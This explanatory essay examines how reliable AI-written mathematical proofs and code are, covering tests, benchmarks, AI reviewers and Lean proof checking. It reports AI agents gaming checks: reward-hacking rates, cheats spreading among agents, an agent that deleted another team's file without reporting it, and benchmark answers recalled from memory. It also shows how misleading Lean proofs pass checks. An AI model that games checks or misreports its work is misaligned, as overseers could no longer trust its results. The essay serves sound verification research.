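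OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and replacing an outdated citation. The withdrawals and revisions affected about 2% of the papers. The error rate could be higher, since few people can have read many of the papers so soon. More than a month later, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, still counted three retractions. That is encouraging, but there may be undiscovered errors in papers that nobody has examined closely.

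Errors can also spread further when papers build on each other. One of the most important papers in the release proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is a version of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. The proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release, so a reader would have to check those as well. No outsider had confirmed them when Leech and colleagues wrote about the release four days later.

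The release nevertheless contained extraordinary mathematics. A 199-page paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been unable to rule out zeros in any strip of fixed width. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis the following month, and it implies this result, so there are now two separate reasons to believe the result. A collection like this would be well worth having despite three withdrawals, as long as readers know which papers to rely on.

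### Errors in human proofs

Human mathematicians make the same kinds of mistake. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem and Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem were both flawed. Leech and colleagues think repairs like those made to the 14 papers are normal in research at this level. The human solutions for First Proof's second round also went to a referee first, and their authors then revised some of them.

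When a model and an expert disagree, the expert may be wrong. If one of those human solutions had still contained an error that its referee missed, a grader who relied on it would have marked a model's correct answer wrong. A disagreement is therefore a reason to check both arguments.

None of this shows whether AI-written proofs are wrong more often than human ones. Referees have usually reviewed published human proofs, so the fair comparison would be with human first drafts, and nobody has counted the errors in those. The error rate for AI proofs also depends heavily on who posts them. OpenAI withdrew three of 722 papers, while Litt thought nearly all the papers he counted on the Hodge conjecture were nonsense.

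### Riehl's proposal

Emily Riehl worries that people will use AI to produce plausible but wrong proofs faster than mathematicians can vet them. First Proof's October round supports her concern. GPT-6 Astra wrote its ten answers for $36, and about thirty experts then met for two days to grade the answers from all five systems. Assigning two referees to each of OpenAI's 722 papers would require 1,444 reports, and those papers can be much longer than First Proof's.

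In a 2025 talk, a speaker proposed a stricter rule for AI-written proofs, under which "artificially generated mathematical text" would not count as a proof until a proof assistant had verified it. Buzzard (2025), in *Discussion*, shared her slide with other Lean users, and a long debate followed. The slide also called for an argument "communicated in natural language text", which Buzzard took to mean something that looks like a maths paper.

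Riehl said she meant to be provocative but was happy to defend the idea, and that she had deliberately set a higher standard for AI. A human proof usually has more evidence behind it than appears on the page, because its author can often supply a missing argument. Even when a human proof contains a mistake, she added, the theorem is often true. A person who posts a model's proof without understanding it can't supply its missing arguments.

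The mathematician Timothy Chow objected that the source of an argument doesn't matter, only how well somebody has vetted it. He also doubted that anyone could separate human proofs from artificial ones. He had once sat on a prize committee that honoured a proof that relied on a computer algebra program, and the proof was neither entirely human nor entirely AI-generated. He later warmed to the double standard. He thought that most mathematicians see little value in proof assistants, but dislike AI-written proofs so much that they might accept proof assistants as a defence against them.

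Jason Rute, another participant, asked about a mathematician who gets a proof from AI and then understands it fully. Riehl replied that the answer depends partly on the proof's length. She said people might be content with a prose proof of a lemma that is simple in retrospect, but wondered why its author wouldn't just formalise it. For harder work, she wanted authors to formalise at least the most delicate steps. Tao suggested a similar compromise of formalising one intricate argument in a paper and relying on the existing literature for the rest.

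Chow also pointed out that a demanding rule gives people a reason to lie. If admitting to AI use means months of work with a proof assistant, many will say they didn't use it. Rute had already met a mathematician who had recently finished his doctorate and didn't want to admit that a key idea in his thesis came from a language model, because he feared what others would think.

This objection was stronger in 2025, when formalising even a simple fact could take experts days. Models now do much of that work, as the Lean proofs in OpenAI's release show, so following Riehl's rule would take an honest author far less work. But someone who understands neither the mathematics nor Lean can also meet the rule more easily. Eric Vergo, a former engineer who supported her proposal, showed this during the discussion by having Claude Code write more than 3,000 lines of Lean over about 100 hours. Lean accepted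 all of it, but Vergo couldn't tell whether the code proved the theorem he had intended.

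## How much can tests and AI reviewers establish?

Passing tests are good evidence that a program works on inputs like those tested. They are much weaker evidence about unusual inputs, and weaker still about what an attacker could do. AI reviewers can find many of the remaining faults, but models tend to miss the same ones, so a second or third AI reviewer may add very little.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

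Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs people give it. If someone tests it on n of these inputs, chosen at random, it passes each test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate p that still gives a program a reasonable chance of passing n random tests, set that chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this result the rule of three, which says that after n random tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

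If a program passes 300 tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1%, with 95% confidence. This means that a program that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests only about once in twenty attempts. It doesn't mean that a program that passes has a 95% chance of failing less than 1% of the time, because that chance also depends on how good such programs usually are. If a model writes a hundred programs that each fail 1% of the time, about five will pass all the tests.

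At a failure rate of 1%, a dog groomer with ten bookings a day would lose about one booking every ten days. A service with a million uses a day could have 10,000 failures a day and still pass all 300 tests. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three million tests. That is easy for a sorting function, because a computer can generate the lists and check the results, but impractical if a person has to work out the right answer each time.

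### Inputs nobody tried

The rule of three only covers inputs like those in the tests. For example, an app that calculates pay for night shifts might be tested on 300 shifts from July. Those tests give no evidence about whether it will pay people correctly on the night the clocks go back in autumn, when a shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. lasts nine hours instead of eight.

Programmers rarely choose tests at random. They pick cases that seem likely to go wrong, such as an empty list or a customer with two e-mail addresses, and ten of these may reveal more faults than a thousand ordinary ones. But the 3/n limit doesn't apply to tests chosen this way, because nobody knows how often such inputs come up in real use.

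Attackers choose their inputs too, so for security, whether a harmful input exists matters much more than how rare it is. Suppose one request in ten million reveals another customer's address. Random testing would probably miss it, and ordinary customers would rarely trigger it by accident, but an attacker who works out the request can send it repeatedly. In the groomer's app, finding such a request only required deleting the end of a normal one.

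### When the same model writes the tests

Agents often write the tests as well as the code. Suppose a librarian asks for a program that charges "20p a day for books kept more than two weeks". Someone borrows a book on 1 March and returns it on 16 March, one day late. The librarian wants to charge 20p, but the agent may write a program that charges for every day since the loan, which comes to £3.00. If the agent also writes the test from the same interpretation, the test will check for £3.00 and the program will pass.

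Such tests still catch code that doesn't match the model's interpretation of the request, and they fail if a later change alters the fee. But they can't reveal a misreading that went into both the code and the test.

The librarian might catch it herself, though, even if she can't read code. She only needs to see a line such as "borrowed 1 March, returned 16 March, fee £3.00". Someone who can't program can ask for the tests as a list of plain examples and supply a few of the answers from their own records. Tests can also check some properties of a program's output without anyone working out the right answer in advance. For instance, a sorted list must contain the same items as the original, in increasing order.

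The rule of three also requires that the tests didn't influence the program. Agents usually break this condition, because they revise the code whenever a test fails. After enough rounds, the program may pass because the agent has fitted it to those particular tests. At the extreme, a program could store the 300 expected answers, pass every test and fail on everything else. A programmer can guard against this by keeping some tests back until the end. If the agent then sees the results and revises the program again, those tests have influenced the program too.

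### SWE-bench Verified

The problems with tests also affect benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the usual benchmark for coding. It contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and each issue comes with tests based on the fix the project adopted. The model receives the issue and the code but not the tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after experts screened 1,699 problems to remove unfair ones. It stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

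OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that some tests fail correct work. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously flawed. In one problem, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different name would have failed.

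The other reason is that some of the answers were in the models' training data, because the projects are public. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the engineers had considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required an option that the description didn't, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the option from the project's release notes. NIST, the US standards agency, counts it as cheating when an agent solves a test task with information it wouldn't have in a realistic setting.

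So a correct fix can fail these tests, and a model can pass them partly from memory. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistency between reviewers. Some of the rejected ones only had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

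METR estimated that inconsistency by including 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so a rejection doesn't always mean a change is bad. The models also had just one attempt each, with no chance to respond to comments as a person normally would. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well out of date, so current models would probably do better.

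METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had wrongly failed a good change. This finding and OpenAI's audit can both be right because the reviewers checked different things. OpenAI's engineers took problems that had given a model trouble and looked for ones where a correct fix could fail, while METR's maintainers checked whether the changes that did fail were correct.

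### Would a maintainer merge it?

One response is to grade code by the standard a maintainer would use. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The requests are informal, so the agent has to infer some of what the maintainer wants from the existing code. The developers also wrote detailed grading criteria, and a change that fails any of the "blocking" criteria scores zero, however good the rest is.

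Many of these criteria concern thoroughness. For example, a request might report a bug in one part of the program when a similar part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the reported bug will pass a test for it, but a maintainer would send the change back. The copied delivery-date function had the same problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch in October 2026, with 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The eight models that Cognition lists scored between 44% and 55% on the previous version and between 18% and 46% on the new one. Models that are about equally good at fixing what they are told to fix may differ a lot in how much they notice for themselves, though the larger size of the new tasks could also explain part of the spread.

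Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it isn't a neutral party. Epoch AI, a research group that rates benchmarks, labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" (*SWE-bench Verified*) and the previous version of Cognition's benchmark "Not enough info" (*FrontierCode 1.1*).

Even a perfect benchmark of this kind would be of limited help to a vibe coder. It works because people who know each project have written down what a good change must do. Naur called this kind of knowledge the theory of the program. A vibe-coded app has nobody with that knowledge to write the criteria.

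### Gaming the check

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the test was meant to ensure, which AI researchers usually call reward hacking. Developers train models partly by rewarding work that passes automatic checks. If a shortcut also passes, training rewards it as much as a real solution, and the model may learn to take shortcuts in other tasks.

Agents differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

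The small differences may not mean much, because the range of uncertainty for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Gray Swan defines cheating fairly broadly, to include crossing a boundary as well as tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The agent would have passed a check that measured only free space.

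Even a low rate of cheating can make test results unreliable on hard tasks. Suppose an agent can properly solve 90 of 100 easy tasks but only 10 of 100 hard ones, and it passes the check by cheating on a tenth of the tasks it can't solve. It will pass 91 easy tasks, one of them by cheating, and 19 hard tasks, nine of them by cheating. Cheats therefore make up about 1% of its passes on easy tasks but nearly half on hard ones.

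Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round. People give an agent much the same instruction when they tell it to keep going until the tests pass. The 33% rate is far above the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tracker, but the tasks and models differ, so people can't use either source to predict how often an agent will cheat on their own project.

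In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat and an AI reviewer's rejection of it, compared with 94% when they saw that a cheat had been accepted. Someone who runs several agents on one project may therefore need to remove rejected cheats from the shared record.

Cheating is difficult to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually rely on human inspection or an AI judge, both of which can be unreliable. Efroni instead builds a known loophole into each task so that software can detect when an agent uses it. This makes the count of cheats much more dependable, but the loopholes in an ordinary project are unplanned and unknown.

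### Three reviewers

An AI reviewer checks the code or proof for mistakes, so it can find faults that no test covers. It also costs far less than a human reviewer, so it is tempting to use several. If each reviewer misses 20% of flaws and their errors are independent, the chance that three reviewers all miss a given flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

AI reviewers' errors may not be independent. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, and 10% of all flaws are of a kind that none of them can detect. Each reviewer then misses one in nine of the other flaws. If those misses are independent, all three miss the same one with probability (1/9)³, or about 0.14%. Together the reviewers miss about 10.1% of all flaws.

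| Number of reviewers | Flaws missed if errors are independent | Flaws missed if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

The second reviewer helps a good deal in both columns. Further reviewers help almost not at all if they share a blind spot. Extra reviewers also add false alarms. If each one wrongly objects to 5% of good changes, at least one of three will object to about 14% of them.

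Comparing the reviewers' lists won't reveal the blind spot. If two reviewers each find 80 out of 100 flaws, their lists will have about 64 flaws in common if they are independent, and about 71 if they share the blind spot. Their lists agree more because they miss the same flaws, and this closer agreement looks reassuring.

The 10% figure is only an example. Nobody knows the blind spot's true size, but there are good reasons to think it exists. Models learn from much of the same text. When Riehl asked several of them about her field, each made the same wrong assumption about idempotents. In First Proof's June round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA system relied on similar pairs of unsupported lemmas for the same problem. Reviewers also work from the same request, so if it omits the rule for who may see which records, they may all fail to notice.

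Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that when a model gives him a promising argument in his mathematical research, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it and then reads it critically himself. He says the models' objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because their errors aren't independent.

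His distinction between objections and agreement makes sense even if the models are quite unreliable. An objection usually points to a particular line that a mathematician can check, while a report of no errors gives the reader nothing to check. If an AI referee had objected to the inequalities in First Proof's problem about boxes, a reader could have confirmed the mistake in a minute without trusting the referee.

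### Reviewing one's own work

A model may be an especially poor judge of its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference will tend to approve its own code for the same reasons it wrote the code that way.

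Models also tend to agree with the user. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) warns people not to take an AI's agreement as proof that code is correct or secure. It recommends asking questions that don't suggest a preferred answer. "Who can read this table?" is likely to be more useful than "This is secure now, isn't it?"

Deng and colleagues' experiment with 70 known flaws gives a rough measure of how much self-review helps. When the agent was asked to review its changes, a flaw came back in 24% of runs, compared with 26% without the request. With 210 runs in each set-up, that is a difference of four or five runs, which could easily be chance. Standard security instructions helped much more than this general request.

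### What AI reviewers catch

Separate reviewers can do much better. In Deng and colleagues' audit of 200 apps, AI agents read the code and listed suspected flaws, and another agent tried to exploit each one on the live site. People eventually confirmed 56% of the suspected flaws, and 92% of those still on the list after the attacks had been tried. Trying an attack can produce evidence that it works, which is much more convincing than an agent's opinion of the code.

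The number of flaws the agents missed is harder to estimate. The outside experts who checked 20 of the apps found nothing new, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with missed flaws in up to about 14% of all the apps. This assumes that the 20 were a random sample and that the experts would have found any flaw in them.

AI reviewers sometimes find things that experienced people have overlooked. While Cognition was checking its benchmark, an agent discovered a security hole in a change that a project had already adopted. People confirmed the hole and reported it to the maintainers. Human review is also fairly uneven, as METR's maintainers showed, so an AI reviewer could miss a lot and still be as good as a busy colleague.

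The results are less encouraging for proofs. Three of the four systems in First Proof's June round tried to check their own answers, but referees still failed more than half of the round's answers. The faulty inequalities about boxes, an elementary error, got past one system's checks. These results don't give a miss rate for the AI checks, because they leave out the wrong drafts that the systems caught and threw away.

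Prose proofs are difficult for an AI to referee partly because they can't be tried out the way a live website can. The AI can test a claim on examples, and a counterexample shows that the claim is false. But a proof can fail because it uses a theorem where it doesn't apply, and Idrissi finds that a model can make one such mistake amid a great deal of sensible mathematics.

### Checking the reviewer

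Idrissi accepts that it would be reasonable to rely on AI reviewers for a task if they became more reliable than people at it. But he asks how anyone would know they were still reliable after people stopped checking, since a model may behave differently after an update or on a new subject. He therefore wants independent audits to continue even for systems with a good record.

One way to audit a reviewer is to give it work with known mistakes and count how many it misses. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an AI monitor that looks for cheating by agents on examples that people had already identified, and still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. People can only include mistakes they know about, so this method won't reveal any blind spots that people and models share.

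The other way is to have experts re-examine a random sample of what the reviewer approved. Suppose a journal wants to know how many of the proofs its AI referee accepts are wrong. If experts check 60 accepted proofs and find no errors, the error rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. To lower that bound to 1%, they would have to check 300 and still find no errors. With two experts for each proof, as in First Proof, that would take 600 reports. The result would apply only to that version of the AI referee and to the kinds of proofs in the sample.

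## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

A machine-checked proof guarantees that a formal statement follows from a few basic axioms, as long as the checking software works. It doesn't show that the statement means what people think it means. Proof checkers became much more trustworthy during 2026, so for AI-written proofs in Lean, a misread statement is now probably a bigger risk than a false step.

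Unlike an AI reviewer, a proof checker applies fixed rules that people can examine, and it gives the same verdict every time. But its verdict can be hard to interpret, as Eric Vergo found when he couldn't tell what his AI-written Lean code had proved. On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions on his blog, Xena, for anyone who hears that a proof "is checked in Lean", especially if an AI wrote it:

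1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Vergo could answer only the second.

### Does the statement match the claim?

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right at first glance:

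`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0, so the statement is false. The repair is to require a and b to be positive:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Both conditions are necessary, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³ and 1³ + 0³ = 1³. A condition on c is unnecessary, since two positive numbers can't add up to 0.

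Lean compiles the faulty version without an error, because a false statement is still meaningful. Nobody could prove it, though, so anyone who tried would probably find the mistake. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If someone types `a < 0` instead of `a > 0` in the repaired version, the statement becomes trivially true, because no natural number is below 0 and the statement therefore applies to no numbers. Lean will accept a very short proof of it. An agent told to keep going until the code compiles could finish in seconds, with a proof that contains no false step.

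A more common problem is that the code proves less than the paper claims. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the paper's main theorem doesn't appear in the code even as an unproved statement. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, with no restrictions. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, though Buzzard considers that also impressive.

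OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formal proofs were incomplete. He had no reason to expect the other theorems to fail his four tests, but nobody had yet applied them to many of those theorems. None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew had Lean code.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, from an AI-written website, describes the same problem on a smaller scale. Six kernels accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but 13 statements on its pages went beyond what the files proved.

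### Thousands of lines of definitions

Anyone who knows some arithmetic can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Other theorems use concepts that take far longer to define. If Mathlib has the definitions, a reader can rely on the experts who vetted them. Otherwise the author has to supply them, and a mistake in a definition changes the theorem just as a mistake in its statement would.

The classification of finite simple groups is an extreme case. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof in 2026. The formal statement of the theorem takes only a few lines, but it relies on Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. The file with the statement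 draws on more than 250,000 lines of that library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that fix what the theorem means. Most of the sporadic groups aren't yet in Mathlib, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of them.

He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If the AI had defined one sporadic group wrongly and described some other group instead, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no proof could exist. This is a good reason to think that no definition is too narrow, but it doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it fits groups it shouldn't, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

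A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture is even longer, at more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, not counting any proof. Litt's eleven nonsense papers on that conjecture were in prose, but an author could make such a paper look more convincing by adding a Lean proof of a different statement with the same name, and few readers would read all the definitions.

### Compiling the code

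When Lean compiles a proof, it reads every file, works out the complete argument behind the author's commands and passes it to the kernel. This takes seconds for a short file. In September 2026, Anthropic released a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof is more than 13.4 million lines long, according to Xena Project's *FLT* (2026).

Anthropic had asked Buzzard to look at the proof. He first isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The computer then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and even there the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as the whole of Mathlib.

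Few people have access to such a machine, so most readers of a very long proof must trust someone else's report that it compiles. A proof may also stop compiling when Lean changes. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files no longer compiled under the newest release, although their theorems were still true. The site's AI repaired both without changing what they proved.

### Does the code prove that statement?

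Code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. The simplest way is to assume the result:

```
axiom shortcut : 2 + 2 = 5
theorem surprise : 2 + 2 = 5 := shortcut
```

Lean allows authors to add axioms, so it compiles this file. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof and produces only a warning. Readers can find both tricks by having Lean list the axioms behind a theorem. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, so any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

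Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, made seven small Lean files that all compile. One correctly proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is a prime number. Listing the axioms exposed two of the six misleading files, and running the proofs through the kernel again exposed one that had skipped it. The other three passed every automatic check, including a second kernel, because each proved a true statement in which familiar words or symbols had an unfamiliar meaning. Only someone who read the definitions would notice. Such a file could also be made by accident, since someone defining "prime" can easily forget to exclude 1.

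The editor's display isn't reliable evidence either. Lean's editor puts blue check marks beside a theorem once it has a proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows these marks next to a nonsensical proof a few lines long. A bug in how Lean cuts up pieces of text caused this, and Ilunga's team found it while trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The kernel wasn't at fault, and Lean's developers have fixed the bug.

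The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says the check marks are good enough for everyday work by people who are trying to write a valid proof. It groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with proofs by authors who are trying to mislead, and recommends a tool called comparator for both. A person writes the intended statement in a separate file that uses only trusted definitions, and comparator checks that the theorem in the large library has the same statement, so nobody has to search millions of lines for a symbol whose meaning the author has changed.

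### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's fourth question concerns the kernel. If a kernel accepts even one contradiction, it can be used to prove anything. For instance, if it accepted 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by any number x would give 0 = x. Every number would equal 0, so every equation would be true.

This danger became real in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians had tried for almost a century to prove or disprove the conjecture. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof produced with the help of AI, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's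 developers had a fix within an hour.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Lean users can define a new type of object by listing the ways to build one. A tree, for example, might be a point with a list of smaller trees attached. Because the smaller trees sit inside another type, a list, the kernel rewrites the definition in a simpler form. If part of the definition played no role in building the object, the rewriting dropped that part before the kernel had checked it. Kumar's file had an invalid expression in such a part. Lean would normally have caught the expression earlier, but the file sent its definition straight to the kernel.

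Careful users already ran a second checker, nanoda, which another programmer had written independently. Kumar's file passed that too. Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel missed, but Kumar's version was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let the invalid expression through. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen a report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had followed the official code for that part. Proof checkers can therefore miss the same errors, as AI reviewers can, if the code of one is based on another's.

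Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames Lean's design, which builds rules for complicated definitions into the kernel. Some other proof assistants construct the same definitions from a few simple rules. This is tedious, but a mistake in the construction can't produce a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step. Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

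Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence against that second point. An OpenAI model that specialises in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A deliberate search turned up these mistakes, so they don't show how often a second checker would catch a false proof in practice. Paulson's point about design still stands, although he acknowledges that Isabelle, the proof assistant he helped create, has had such bugs too.

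### Proving the checkers correct

A proof assistant can be unsound because of a flaw in its logic or in the program that applies that logic. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) addresses the logic by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed how to translate the usual axioms of set theory into a logic in the same family as Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the logic would then also be a contradiction in that extended set theory, which most mathematicians would find very surprising.

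The Collatz bug was in the program. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean developer Joachim Breitner explains why ruling out such bugs became urgent. AI models had become very good at finding them, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one to avoid writing a difficult proof. Breitner hasn't yet seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to. But agents do cheat on ordinary tests, so it made sense to prepare.

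On 30 July, Breitner started work with Claude on a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic. It could handle much of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow. He then turned to a checker that would be proved once, in advance, never to accept a false theorem. Claude wrote both this checker, called con-leche, and its proof under his close supervision. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche could check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

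This is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A programming mistake could make con-leche accept a false theorem only if the proof that rules out such mistakes were also wrong and the official kernel had missed the error. That is much less likely than one ordinary bug. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematics does.

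The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. To guard against them, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation follows the same method. A bug in one language's compiler is very unlikely to turn up in the other's. De Moura's next concern is size. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, some people propose libraries of more than a billion, and the current way of running outside checkers can't handle that scale.

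### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in a day

These tools had been part of Lean for about five weeks when Levent Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and no person understood it. It was almost the only evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, whereas a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had added little to what mathematicians already believed. Buzzard said he had been 99.9% confident in that theorem before the formal proof.

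The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, answering Buzzard's four questions in turn. The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file. Volunteers then put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools, one of them comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Several checkers accepted the proof, including Lean's official kernel, con-leche, its Rust translation, and others by outside programmers in various languages. The checkers read an export that contained only the proof and couldn't run any commands, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

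Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran most of the checks, said he was more confident of this proof than of any other he had encountered, although neither he nor anyone else understood it (interview quoted in Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026). His confidence makes sense, since few prose proofs have had even two referees check every step. Mathematicians have since begun the much slower work of explaining the proof.

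The answer to the first question mattered most because only that answer relied on human judgement. Mathlib's statement takes up one line of code. It asserts that if the zeta function equals 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The hypothesis has always left out the negative even numbers, which are well-known zeros, and the statement would be false without that exclusion.

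Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that the first formal version had no exception for s = 1 until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition assigns one there. If that value had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been false even if the Riemann hypothesis were true. The assigned value is about −0.977, so the exception makes no difference. But it took people who knew both number theory and Lean to notice the possible problem, and they did so long before anyone had a proof.

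Alpöge's release also proves a more general result about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. The statements of that result came with the proof instead of from Mathlib, so readers have more to check. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a short version of the proof, with about 76,000 lines. A person has to read about twenty lines of statements and the list of axioms to know what it proves. This version uses a later edition of Mathlib, and Sutherland noted that some of the underlying definitions differ. He had not formally checked that they are equivalent.

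### From theorems to programs

Programs can have machine-checked proofs too. The theorem is then that the program meets its specification on every input, which no number of tests can establish. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) thinks this suits AI well, because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense when a checker will reject it and the model has to try again. He would prefer AI-written code with such a proof to handwritten code "with all its artisanal bugs".

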